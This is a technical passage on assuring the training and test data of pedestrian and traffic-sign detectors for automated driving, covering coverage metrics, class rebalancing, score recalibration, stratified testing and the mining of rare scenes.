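A single image is enough to cover a combination under this definition. Cheng and colleagues address this with k-projection coverage, where k corresponds to t. Experts give each level a weight. The weights of the levels in a combination, usually multiplied together, determine how many images it needs. If fog has a weight of 3 and wheelchair users have a weight of 4, the dataset needs 12 images of wheelchair users in fog. To calculate coverage, the developers add up the images in all the combinations, counting each combination only up to its required number, and divide by the total number required. If only five images show wheelchair users in fog, they contribute five of the required 12, and 5,000 spare images of adults in dry weather would not make up the shortfall.

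The 20 traffic conditions give 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples to cover (the paper prints 10,260 triples, which seems to be a mistake). Thousands of images could cover them, whereas the full grid would need billions. The weights express how important the experts think each level is, but the formula doesn't connect them to the number of examples a network needs to learn from.

### A traffic-sign dataset

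Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a traffic-sign detector for British roads. The report, which BSI (the British standards body) published in January 2025, shows how to apply an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Among other things, the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. Hawkins lists six features of the environment that could affect it:

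- rain: none, low, medium or high
- fog: none, low, medium or high
- glare angle: none, 0, 30 or 60
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
- obscuration of the sign: none, 10 per cent or 50 per cent
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

The report requires the data to be complete, representing each viable combination of these features, and balanced, with an equal number of samples for each sign in the British traffic-sign regulations. The developers start with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads.

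The completeness requirement could be demanding, based on a calculation that is not in the report. The six features can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. Crossing these combinations with the 43 classes gives 74,304 cells. Even if each image showed one sign and filled a different cell, more than 22,000 cells would stay empty. The table below gives the same calculation for smaller combinations, with averages that assume one sign per image and an even spread across cells.

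| What the developers count | Conditions alone | With 43 sign classes | Average images per cell, with classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single levels | 21 | 903 | 346 |
| Pairs of levels | 183 | 7,869 | 99 |
| Triples of levels | 847 | 36,421 | 29 |
| Full combinations | 1,728 | 74,304 | 0.7 |

These counts are upper limits. Hawkins requires only viable combinations and later changes the list of classes. But even if half of the full combinations were impossible, each remaining combination would have only about 1.4 images on average. The developers also set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600.

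Real images are not spread evenly, so some combinations can have far fewer than the average of 99 images for each pair and class. If one image in 200 showed heavy rain, there would be 260 such images, or about six per sign class, before dividing them further by fog, glare or damage. Hawkins reports a shortage of images with high levels of rain.

To meet the requirements, the developers remove German signs that don't apply on British roads. This makes the data more relevant but doesn't add British signs that Germany lacks. They also merge several rare classes of caution sign, each for a particular kind of wildlife, into one class. The dataset has far more speed restriction signs than necessary, so they use only a sample. Finally, they add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and check a random sample of the generated images for relevance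 and accuracy.

Merging the wildlife signs into one class raises the image count per class without adding any images. For example, 900 images of deer signs and 20 of each of five other wildlife signs make a merged class of 1,000. But the claim changes from "the data covers each of these six signs" to "the data covers wildlife signs". That may be good enough if the car should respond to all six in the same way, which the hazard analysis can help establish. The network still has to recognise a toad sign as a wildlife sign, though, and it has no more images of toad signs to learn from than before. A merged class can easily contain a hidden subclass, so the developers should keep the original labels and report the miss rate for each sign separately.

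The merger is also hard to reconcile with the balance requirement, which covers every sign in the regulations. Developers who decide that a group of signs needs only one class should amend the requirement and explain why, so that an assessor can judge the decision. Even if equal class counts are a good target, discarding images of speed signs at random may remove the few that show a speed sign in heavy rain. The developers therefore need to measure combinatorial coverage again after the cut.

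Synthetic rain can fill an empty cell in the table, but it is unclear how well it represents real rain. The report's table of images by condition has dashes instead of counts, so readers can't calculate the resulting coverage. Omitting the counts is understandable in a teaching example, but a real assurance case would need them.

### Distances in a network's feature space

Distance-based coverage compares images using the network's feature vectors, whereas all the measures so far depend on attributes that somebody has named. A feature vector is a list of numbers that the network computes from an image's pixels, and images that the network treats alike tend to have vectors close together. Developers can compute vectors for the training images and for a large sample of road recordings. In its simplest form, coverage is the share of recordings whose vectors are within a chosen distance of a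 training image's vector.

This measure can find situations that nobody had listed, as can the search through raw images that Willers and colleagues recommend. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a related measure, surprise adequacy, which gives test inputs a higher score the further they are from the training data. Distances can also help while the car is driving. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) uses them to reject doubtful outputs of a network that predicts lane changes.

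The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on the network that developers are trying to check. If the network has never learned to distinguish a wheelchair user from a seated person at a bus stop, it may give both nearly the same vector, and the wheelchair user will then seem well covered. The choice of distance is also somewhat arbitrary. Retraining changes the vectors, so developers have to repeat the measurement for each new version of the network.

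Other measures record which of the network's internal units, or neurons, respond to the data, but they are a poor guide to quality. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of tests for models that answer questions about images, cites an evaluation in which raising neuron coverage may not help find defects, and therefore judges test suites by the failures they expose. Sahu and Carlan created synthetic images to produce patterns of neuron activity that were missing from a set of stop-sign images. Their model missed 98.33 per cent of the signs in these images, compared with 3.33 per cent in the original ones. The miss rate alone is not enough to tell whether the model has a serious weakness or the images no longer resemble anything on a road.

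### Does higher coverage predict better performance?

If coverage provides the link from data to learned behaviour that the argument needs, a model should perform worse on combinations that were missing from its training data. Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have investigated this with a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC). For a training set S and a test set T, it is

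SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator is the number of combinations that appear in the test set but not in the training set. The result is 0 if the training data contains every combination in the test set, and 1 if it contains none of them.

One encouraging result comes from a study of models that decide whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports that a model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on another set of 10,849, but a model trained on the smaller set did not lose accuracy on the larger one. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) confirms that the larger set came from Southern California and the smaller from Northern California. In a talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report that the northern images contained 98 per cent of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained only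 88 per cent of the northern ones, so the smaller set was more varied.

Coverage would have predicted the direction of the drop, and the number of images the opposite direction. But this is only one pair of datasets, and two regions can differ in many ways besides the listed attributes.

Cody and colleagues ran a more controlled test with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its region in the feature space of an autoencoder. They then divided the test images into those that were covered and those that were not, counting an image as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values appeared in the training data.

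| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

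Accuracy was higher on covered images than on uncovered ones at every angle, which supports using coverage to find difficult test cases. Cody and colleagues also conclude that coverage correlates with error, in reply to critics who had denied it. But the error correlates with the share of training pairs missing from the test set. A safety argument needs the share of test pairs missing from training, which stayed between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent.

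At a rotation of 90 degrees, the network misclassified about four in five covered images, although it had seen all of their listed pairs in training. The likely explanation is that rotation caused the errors and most of the attributes hardly change when a digit is rotated. When the researchers left out the autoencoder region, the only attribute they had chosen to reflect rotation, they found no correlation between coverage and error.

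They then compared two training sets. One had 9,000 digits, all rotated by 15 degrees, and the other had 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. On 30,000 test images rotated by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, the more varied set left 232 images uncovered and the other left 1,337. Accuracy on covered images was 85 per cent with the varied set and 75 per cent with the other. Better coverage may account for some of the gain, but the varied set was also a third larger and included one of the test angles, and either difference could explain much of it.

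Additional training on uncovered images alone brought no improvement at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, and adding 50 or 100 of them to a random sample made the results worse. Drawing extra images more broadly, from any region of the feature space that contained uncovered images, did help. This suggests that developers whose driving dataset has no wheelchair users in fog should collect those scenes along with a variety of similar ones, such as other people in fog and wheelchair users in poor visibility.

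Targeted collection has worked elsewhere. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), a classifier trained on criminal records performed acceptably on a random test set but could do badly on minority groups that the data covered poorly. Adding data for these groups improved its performance on them. However, the classifier used tables of attributes, and a person's age in a table is a much simpler input than a child's appearance in a photograph.

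Whether a gap matters also depends on the attribute. Lanus and colleagues excluded particular attribute values from training in experiments on RarePlanes, a dataset of aircraft seen from above. Excluding values of the biome (the type of natural landscape) or the hour of day had a statistically significant effect on precision, recall and their combined score. The tilt of the camera had no significant effect on any of them, and season affected only recall. Developers of a pedestrian detector could run similar experiments to decide which attributes to list. If a detector trained without rain still works well in rain, the team may be able to focus on low sun instead.

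None of these experiments used a pedestrian detector, and they give no general rule for converting a coverage figure into a miss rate. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents another method for testing neural networks, also notes that existing combinatorial methods for deep learning aim to produce diverse tests and do not predict how combinations of conditions will affect a model.

### Wrong labels, missing attributes and single examples

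A pair coverage of 100 per cent means that, for every valid pair on the list, the dataset contains at least one image labelled with both levels, or more if the developers set a higher minimum. But the labels may be wrong, and few teams can afford to have people label everything. The problem is greater for end-to-end driving models, because their classes include interactions that last several seconds, such as a motorcycle crossing the car's path.

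In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automate this kind of labelling. They used 90,000 short scenes from vehicles operated by Nuro, a self-driving company, and 68 types of traffic conflict from a US study of human drivers. They estimate that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene, so the full set would take at least 15,000 hours. They first trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce that model's labels from sensor features that the car's software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model.

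SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and its maximum is 1. This is a good result for such a lightweight method, but the reference labels came from a largely automated annotator, so the scores partly reflect agreement between programs. They measure how well SCOUT labels scenes and don't measure driving performance.

False positives distort the counts of rare classes most. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 80 of 80,000 scenes, and a labelling program finds all 80 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will report about 880 examples, of which only one in eleven is real. A developer who requires 500 examples would consider the class covered. People should therefore check a sample of the positive labels for every rare class, which takes far less time than labelling the whole dataset.

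Correct labels do not help if the list lacks an attribute that affects the network's performance. Sahu and Carlan measured a dataset for a model that marks railway tracks in images, and found 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. The weather labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy, but not fog. When they added synthetic fog to the test images, the overlap between the model's output and the correct areas fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. In their stop-sign example, where the labels did not include snow, synthetic snow raised the miss rate from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent. The high coverage figure revealed neither weakness, though the artificial weather may exaggerate these effects.

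Sahu and Carlan point out that a single image can satisfy projection coverage for a critical scenario, for example when all the weights are 1. Requiring only one example makes sense for ordinary software, where many faults appear every time the right inputs occur together, so one test can reveal them. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that training data is different because a model learns from repeated appearances, and a combination that occurs only once may not influence it at all. They therefore measure how often each combination occurs, and they tested the effect of uneven frequencies in a pilot study using several classical learning algorithms and an open dataset.

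Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods for ranking the importance of attributes did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always remove the effect. If this also holds for neural networks that process images, no fixed minimum number of images per pair, whether 50 or 500, can guarantee that a detector has learned the pair. A minimum is still useful for planning data collection, and an empty cell is a good reason to doubt the detector in those conditions. To show that the detector is safe in the conditions of a filled cell, developers also need its miss rate on separate test images from that cell.

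## Should the data match the road or give every class equal weight?

Developers who have images of every listed class must still decide how many each class should get. The 2019 claim requires an "appropriate distribution" without defining one. In recordings of ordinary driving, some classes appear far more often than others. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) calculates that the most common class in nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. In Argoverse 2, a similar dataset, the ratio is 2,500. The rare classes include strollers and, in nuScenes, children.

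A dataset like this may represent the road well, but it gives a network little chance to learn what a stroller looks like. If developers even out the classes, the network trains on more strollers, but the dataset no longer reflects how often they occur. The University of York guidance describes balance as an internal property, which developers can judge from the dataset alone. Representativeness depends on the world outside the dataset. A dataset can have both properties only if the classes are equally common on the road.

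### Three possible targets

The table gives invented figures for three kinds of encounter for the crossing detector. The harm of a miss is relative to missing an adult waiting at the kerb.

| Encounter | Share on the road | Harm of a miss | Miss rate | Share of data, equal weight | Share of data, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult waiting at the kerb | 90% | 1 | 2% | 33.3% | 36% |
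| Adult on the crossing | 9.5% | 10 | 2% | 33.3% | 38% |
| Child stepping out from behind a parked car | 0.5% | 10 | 26% | 33.3% | 26% |

If the data matches the road, only 50 of 10,000 images show a child. With matching data, lowering the average loss in training lowers the expected loss in use. The network's scores will also tend to reflect how often each class occurs. But the network could fail on all 50 images of a child and still have a low average loss.

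Equal weight makes the children count as much as the adults in training. Developers also don't need to estimate how often each class occurs on the road, so this approach does not depend on assumption A1 of the 2017 argument. Hawkins's traffic-sign example requires an equal number of samples for each sign. However, the result depends on how the developers divide the list into classes. If they split "adult on the crossing" into five classes by clothing, these adults will receive five of seven equal shares, even though they appear on the road no more often than before.

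Weighting by risk means multiplying each class's frequency by its severity and its difficulty, measured in the table as the miss rate. The product is the expected harm from misses, so this target is the closest to the top-level claim about residual risk. It is also the hardest to justify, because developers need all three estimates for every class and the miss rate changes whenever they retrain. If the miss rate for children fell to 13 per cent, their share of the data would fall from 26 to about 15 per cent. A high risk also does not guarantee that more images will help, for example when only a child's shoe is visible behind a parked car.

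### Measuring the distance from the road

Developers who want to match the road need to know how far their dataset is from it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this over joint categories, each of which is a full combination of conditions, such as rain on an urban road at night. They consider only road conditions that lie inside the ODD. If πₖ is the share of category k in the dataset and θₖ is its share on the road, the total variation distance is

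D_TV = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

The total variation distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Suppose the road is dry 90 per cent of the time, rainy 8 per cent and foggy 2 per cent, and the dataset contains equal shares of all three conditions. The distance is then ½ × (0.567 + 0.253 + 0.313) = 0.57. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of any group of categories. Here that group is dry weather, which the dataset under-represents by 57 percentage points.

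The paper's other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with their average, mₖ = (πₖ + θₖ)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σ πₖ ln(πₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ θₖ ln(θₖ/mₖ)

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and it is 0.19 in the weather example. It depends on the ratios between category shares as well as their differences. Because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, it stays finite even if a category is missing from one.

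Nobody knows the road distribution exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate it from an initial guess and a set of observations. If the guess for category k is yₖ, and cₖ of n observations fall into that category, the estimate is

(n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

where n₀ is the number of observations that the guess is worth. Since there is rarely a good reason for one exact value of n₀, they use a range, which turns each distance into an interval.

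The paper's numerical example has five factors with two levels each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which gives 32 categories. It uses 1,600 synthetic scenarios that deliberately over-sample difficult conditions, with the weight of adverse weather multiplied by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3, night by 1.25, heavy traffic by 1.2 and low speed by 1.15. With n₀ = 10, the total variation distance is 0.00227 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.00001. As n₀ varies from 5 to 20, the distance ranges from 0.00114 to 0.00452 and the divergence from 0.00000 to 0.00004. The paper concludes that the scenarios are highly representative.

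This conclusion is doubtful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report no separate road observations for the example, and their distances rise almost exactly in proportion to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), as we would expect if they had used the 1,600 scenarios themselves as the observations. Almost any dataset will look representative if the estimate of road frequencies comes mostly from that same dataset. Applying the stated multipliers directly to the initial guess gives a distance of about 0.11, almost 50 times the published figure. The formulas are useful, but developers should take the road frequencies from elsewhere, such as the traffic surveys and weather archives that the paper suggests for the initial guess.

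A small distance between the training data's class distribution and the road's is also weak evidence that the data covers rare classes. If wheelchair users in fog account for one encounter in 10,000, leaving them out adds no more than 0.0001 to the total variation distance. Developers therefore can't use a distance measure in place of a coverage check.

### What a score means after rebalancing

Rebalancing changes the meaning of the network's scores. Suppose a class makes up 1 per cent of what the car meets but 50 per cent of the training data. If the network is calibrated on the training distribution, 90 per cent of the images from that distribution with a score of 0.9 for this class belong to it.

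Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of the class after seeing the image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such an image occurs within the class as outside it.

- In training, the odds beforehand are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the odds afterwards are 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9.
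- On the road, the odds beforehand are 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, so the odds afterwards are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11.
- Odds of 1 to 11 mean a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent.

The calculation uses the same likelihood ratio twice, so it assumes that images within the class, and those outside it, look the same in training as on the road. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) calls this label shift: the class frequencies change but the appearance of each class does not. Developers can easily break this assumption while rebalancing. If their extra images of wheelchair users all come from outside one hospital, the network may partly learn to recognise the hospital, and the corrected score will be wrong.

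Calibration is another weak point. Alexandari and colleagues warn that modern neural networks are not calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that their scores are often over-confident. Calibrating on the rebalanced data is not enough. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a classifier calibrated on its original data needs a correction when the class frequencies change. The correction also passes on any remaining calibration error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which derives the same adjustment for medical tests, notes that this error stays the same size in log odds but may grow or shrink as a probability. If the score of 0.9 should have been 0.95, the road probability is 16.1 per cent, not 8.3.

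A probability of 8.3 per cent may still justify braking, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score corresponds to a road probability of 1 per cent, which is sensible if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Developers who rebalance their data and keep the usual 0.5 threshold have adopted that ratio, perhaps without noticing. It would be better to choose the ratio from the hazard analysis and then set the threshold for each class.

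### Ways to give rare classes more influence

The simplest remedy is over-sampling, which shows the network images of rare classes more often. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, used it to win a nuScenes competition for detectors based on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They sampled the same number of frames for each of ten classes, with repeats, which increased the training set from 28,130 frames to 128,100.

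This changed the balance of objects surprisingly little. Cars fell from 43.7 to 38.2 per cent of all labelled objects, and bicycles rose only from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, because a street scene with a bicycle usually also contains cars. The share of frames with at least one bicycle rose more, from 22 to 31 per cent. Detection performance, which researchers usually measure by average precision (AP), still improved. AP runs from 0 to 100 and is high if a detector finds most objects of a class with few false detections. Adding the new sampling to an otherwise identical detector raised the mean AP over all classes from 37.69 to 42.64.

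Over-sampling repeats the same pictures. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, warn that duplicates slow training and make it easier for the network to memorise the repeated pictures. Developers could remove images of common classes instead, but would lose useful examples.

Loss weighting avoids both problems by leaving the dataset alone and multiplying the loss on each example by a weight for its class. An obvious choice is one divided by the number of examples, which gives every class the same total weight. According to Cui and colleagues, this works poorly on large, very uneven datasets. They argue that the raw count is the wrong measure because new examples increasingly resemble old ones, and propose an effective number of examples:

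Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1)/N

Here n is the number of examples and N is the number of distinct examples that the class could provide. The formula follows from assuming that each new example either duplicates an earlier one or is entirely new. When the examples so far cover Eₙ₋₁ of the N possibilities, the next one is new with probability 1 − Eₙ₋₁/N. This gives Eₙ = 1 + βEₙ₋₁, so the first example adds 1, the second adds β, the third adds β², and so on. Each class then gets a weight of 1/Eₙ.

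The table applies the formula to the object counts from Zhu and colleagues and to an invented class with 200 examples. All weights are relative to the weight of the car class.

| Class | Labelled objects | Weight by raw count | Weight if N = 100,000 | Weight if N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 413,318 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 185,847 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bicycle | 9,478 | 43.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
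| Invented rare class | 200 | 2,067 | 492 | 50 |

If N is 10,000, the 9,478 bicycles have an effective number of 6,124 and the cars have almost exactly 10,000, so a bicycle gets 1.6 times the weight of a car. The formula prevents extreme weights, but the weight of a bicycle depends heavily on N, which nobody can measure directly. Cui and colleagues use one value of N for all classes in a dataset, which is implausible for driving because stop signs vary much less than pedestrians. The large gains they report are on collections of general photographs, not on driving data.

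Other methods weight examples by difficulty. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes the focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1 per cent of its loss, while one at p = 0.5 keeps 25 per cent. Training therefore concentrates on hard examples, whether or not their class is rare. But mislabelled images also count as hard, and Cui and colleagues mention this focus on harmful examples as a side effect.

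Worst-group training, known technically as group distributionally robust optimisation, goes further and replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over all networks: the maximum over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Cascade R-CNN, which missed children far more often than adults in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, shows the difference. Suppose a change to the network would lower the miss rate for children by 10 points and raise it for adults by 1 point. With children at 3 per cent of pedestrians, the overall miss rate would go up by about 0.7 points, so training on the average would tend to reject the change. Worst-group training would favour it.

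The method fits a safety argument well because it aims for a tolerable result in every class. However, it can only protect labelled groups, not hidden subclasses. It can also fail for very small groups. A network can memorise 50 images of wheelchair users, which brings their training loss close to zero. The method then shifts its focus to another group, even if the detector still misses most wheelchair users on the road. If a group is nearly impossible to detect, such as people who are almost entirely hidden, the method may reduce performance on other groups for no real gain.

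### Gains on rare classes and losses on common ones

Peri and colleagues state that class-balanced resampling leads to more false detections of rare classes, as the Bayes' rule calculation would suggest. They tried switching it off for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data, so that training ended with the real class distribution. This improved the CenterPoint detector's results on rare classes but worsened them on common ones, while PointPillars got worse on both.

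Rarity is also only part of the problem, because some rare classes are harder to sense than others. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bicycles and trailers, which are both uncommon in nuScenes. An average trailer reflects 240.3 laser points and an average bicycle only 16.9, so a detector has far less data on each bicycle. The method therefore multiplies a measure of rarity by a measure of sensing difficulty to decide how often to show each frame. This covers part of the risk target but leaves out severity. In one pair of runs, the AP for bicycles rose from 30.6 to 35.9, and results for cars and pedestrians did not get worse in any run. In shorter runs, sampling by frequency alone left the mean AP unchanged.

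The gain did not carry over reliably to KITTI, an older dataset with only 734 cyclists in 514 training frames. The AP for cyclists rose in two of three runs but fell by 0.16 points on average. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that heavy over-sampling from such a small pool concentrates training on too few frames. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERIA* that members of a rare class can differ greatly from one another and that the available examples cover this variety only sparsely. Repeating those examples or giving them more weight cannot add the missing variety.

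Some recent methods use knowledge from models trained on other data. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) trains a camera-only detector with guidance from CLIP, a model that links images to text. *FOMO-3D* (2026) combines lidar and cameras with OWL, a general object detector. One of its experiments replaces OWL with a detector trained on driving images with about the same class imbalance as nuScenes, which shows how much the outside knowledge contributes.

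| Source | Change | AP on rare classes | AP on common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues, CenterPoint | Rebalancing off for the last passes | 4.3 → 7.4 | 77.1 → 73.8 |
| Peri and colleagues, PointPillars | Rebalancing off for the last passes | 2.9 → 1.8 | 66.4 → 54.4 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, CenterPoint | Sampling by rarity and sensing difficulty | 39.3 → 41.0 | 71.2 → 71.6 |
| Vo and colleagues | Guidance from CLIP and other changes | 3.2 → 6.0 | 53.3 → 50.9 |
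| *FOMO-3D* | OWL in place of a detector trained on driving images | 12.2 → 27.6 | 80.1 → 79.9 |

All these results are for nuScenes. For Ahmed and colleagues, "rare" means the five rarest of ten classes; for the others, it means those of 18 classes with fewer than 5,000 objects. Changes can therefore be compared only within each row. The loss on common classes is not inevitable, but it is not negligible either. A fall of 2.4 points for adults and cars could easily matter more for safety than a gain of 2.8 for rare objects, because an automated vehicle meets far more adults and cars.

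The largest gain came from knowledge outside the driving data. FOMO-3D also reached an AP of 29.8 for children, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method. It does not run in real time, so for now it is better suited to labelling recordings than to driving. It also makes the argument about training data harder, because a developer who relies on OWL has to justify its internet training data as well as the driving data, and may have no way to count the wheelchair users in the internet data.

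Part of the remaining weakness comes from confusion between related classes. In the best lidar and camera combination of Peri and colleagues, the AP for children rose from 5.3 to 15.2, still very low, when they stopped penalising confusion with related classes such as adults. Mistaking a child for an adult is much less dangerous than missing the child, so a severity weight should apply to the type of error as well as to the class.

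### Different data for training and verification

Developers can train on whatever class distribution produces the best detector, because the class counts themselves don't affect anyone on the road. Verification data has to support a claim about the road, so the independent team that uses it needs to know how the detector performs in each class and how often it will fail in use. A dataset that matches the road is poorly suited to measuring performance in each class, because it contains few examples of rare classes. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is a wheelchair user, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians will include about three.

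Stratified testing deals with both tasks. The team tests each class separately on enough examples, then combines the miss rates mₖ using road frequencies wₖ as weights:

road miss rate = Σ wₖmₖ

Suppose the team tests the detector on 1,000 adults, 1,000 children and 1,000 wheelchair users and finds miss rates of 5, 25 and 40 per cent. If their shares on the road are 96.9, 3.0 and 0.1 per cent, the miss rate on the road is 0.969 × 5 + 0.030 × 25 + 0.001 × 40 = 5.6 per cent. The plain average of the three rates is 23.3 per cent, which would badly overstate how often the detector fails. Multiplying each term by the severity of a miss for that class would give an estimate of risk from the same tests.

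This approach increases the sampling uncertainty in the road miss rate. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random sample of 3,000, because the team tested fewer adults. But the team can estimate the miss rate for wheelchair users to within about 3 points either way, with 95 per cent confidence. The assurance case needs to include this figure as well as the combined one, because wheelchair users contribute only 0.04 points to the combined 5.6 per cent.

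The weights are uncertain too. If the assumed road frequencies differ from the true ones by a total variation distance D, the error in the road miss rate is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest class miss rates. In the example, the gap is 35 points, so a distance of 0.02 could change the result by at most 0.7 points.

*Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026), a study of short-wave infrared cameras for driving, already uses parts of this method. It favours images with rare classes when selecting its test set, and estimates uncertainty by stratified bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test results within each group. Even so, some combinations, such as bicyclists in snow, had too few examples for reliable results. The study also uses weighted averages to allow for the remaining imbalance, but for a safety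 argument, the weights would have to reflect how often each group occurs on the road.

Reweighting corrects the proportions between classes but doesn't change the examples within each class. If all 1,000 wheelchair users were recorded crossing the same car park on a sunny day, multiplying the 40 per cent miss rate by the right road frequency will not make it a fair estimate for a wet high street. The team must also separate the test recordings before the developers over-sample. Otherwise, copies of the same wheelchair user may end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector will score well on people who were in its training data.

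## How are rare and dangerous situations supplied to the training data?

Over-sampling and loss weights help only if the dataset already contains examples of a rare class, and it may contain hardly any of the most critical situations.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle once per million kilometres. Developers would have to record 1 billion kilometres to expect 1,000 examples. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take 200 years. Waymo's cars, which covered about 3.2 million kilometres a week in late 2025, would take about six years. Most of the children would probably appear in dry weather, so a class such as "partly hidden child in fog" might still have almost no examples.

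Developers cannot stage rare and dangerous situations at scale for safety, cost and legal reasons, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). They therefore combine several sources of real and synthetic examples.

### Collecting, mining and staging real examples

Targeted collection means sending cars to places where the missing class is more common. If children run out 20 times as often per kilometre near schools at the end of the school day, collecting 1,000 examples requires 50 million kilometres instead of a billion. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the problem of planning a collection that covers the most conditions missing from the dataset over the shortest distance. This suits snow or school traffic, because developers know roughly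 when and where to find them, but it helps little with events they can't predict, such as a sofa falling off a lorry.

A company with a fleet on the road can also search its recordings for these situations. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual cycle, called a data engine or data flywheel. Software flags scenes where the model seems to have made a mistake, and annotators label them. The developers then retrain the model and install it in the cars, which record new mistakes.

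Searching recorded driving for rare scenes yields very few of them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search at Waymo, where software had already labelled the recordings with detected objects and their movements. Rules and a multimodal language model then looked for scenes such as cut-ins, construction zones and debris on the road. They selected 6,888 miles from 6,391,012 miles of driving, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that selection, or about 0.03 per cent of the total. Because the rules rely on detected objects, they can easily miss a pedestrian whom the detector never found, which may be the kind of example the dataset needs most.

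Disagreement between models can reveal some of these weaknesses. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and colleagues trained five copies of a lidar detector from different starting values and looked for objects that the copies scored very differently. Scores also vary for objects that are hard for any detector to see, so they discarded distant objects and those with few laser points. Large vehicles, which stood in for rare objects, then made up 25 per cent of the selection, compared with 14 per cent before this filter and 3 per cent in a random selection. A different method, which selects objects whose feature vectors have few others nearby, reached 31 per cent.

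*VLMine* (2024) uses a vision-language model to describe images in keywords, then selects images with uncommon keywords. This could find images of a wheelchair even if the detector has no class for wheelchairs, as long as the keywords include "wheelchair".

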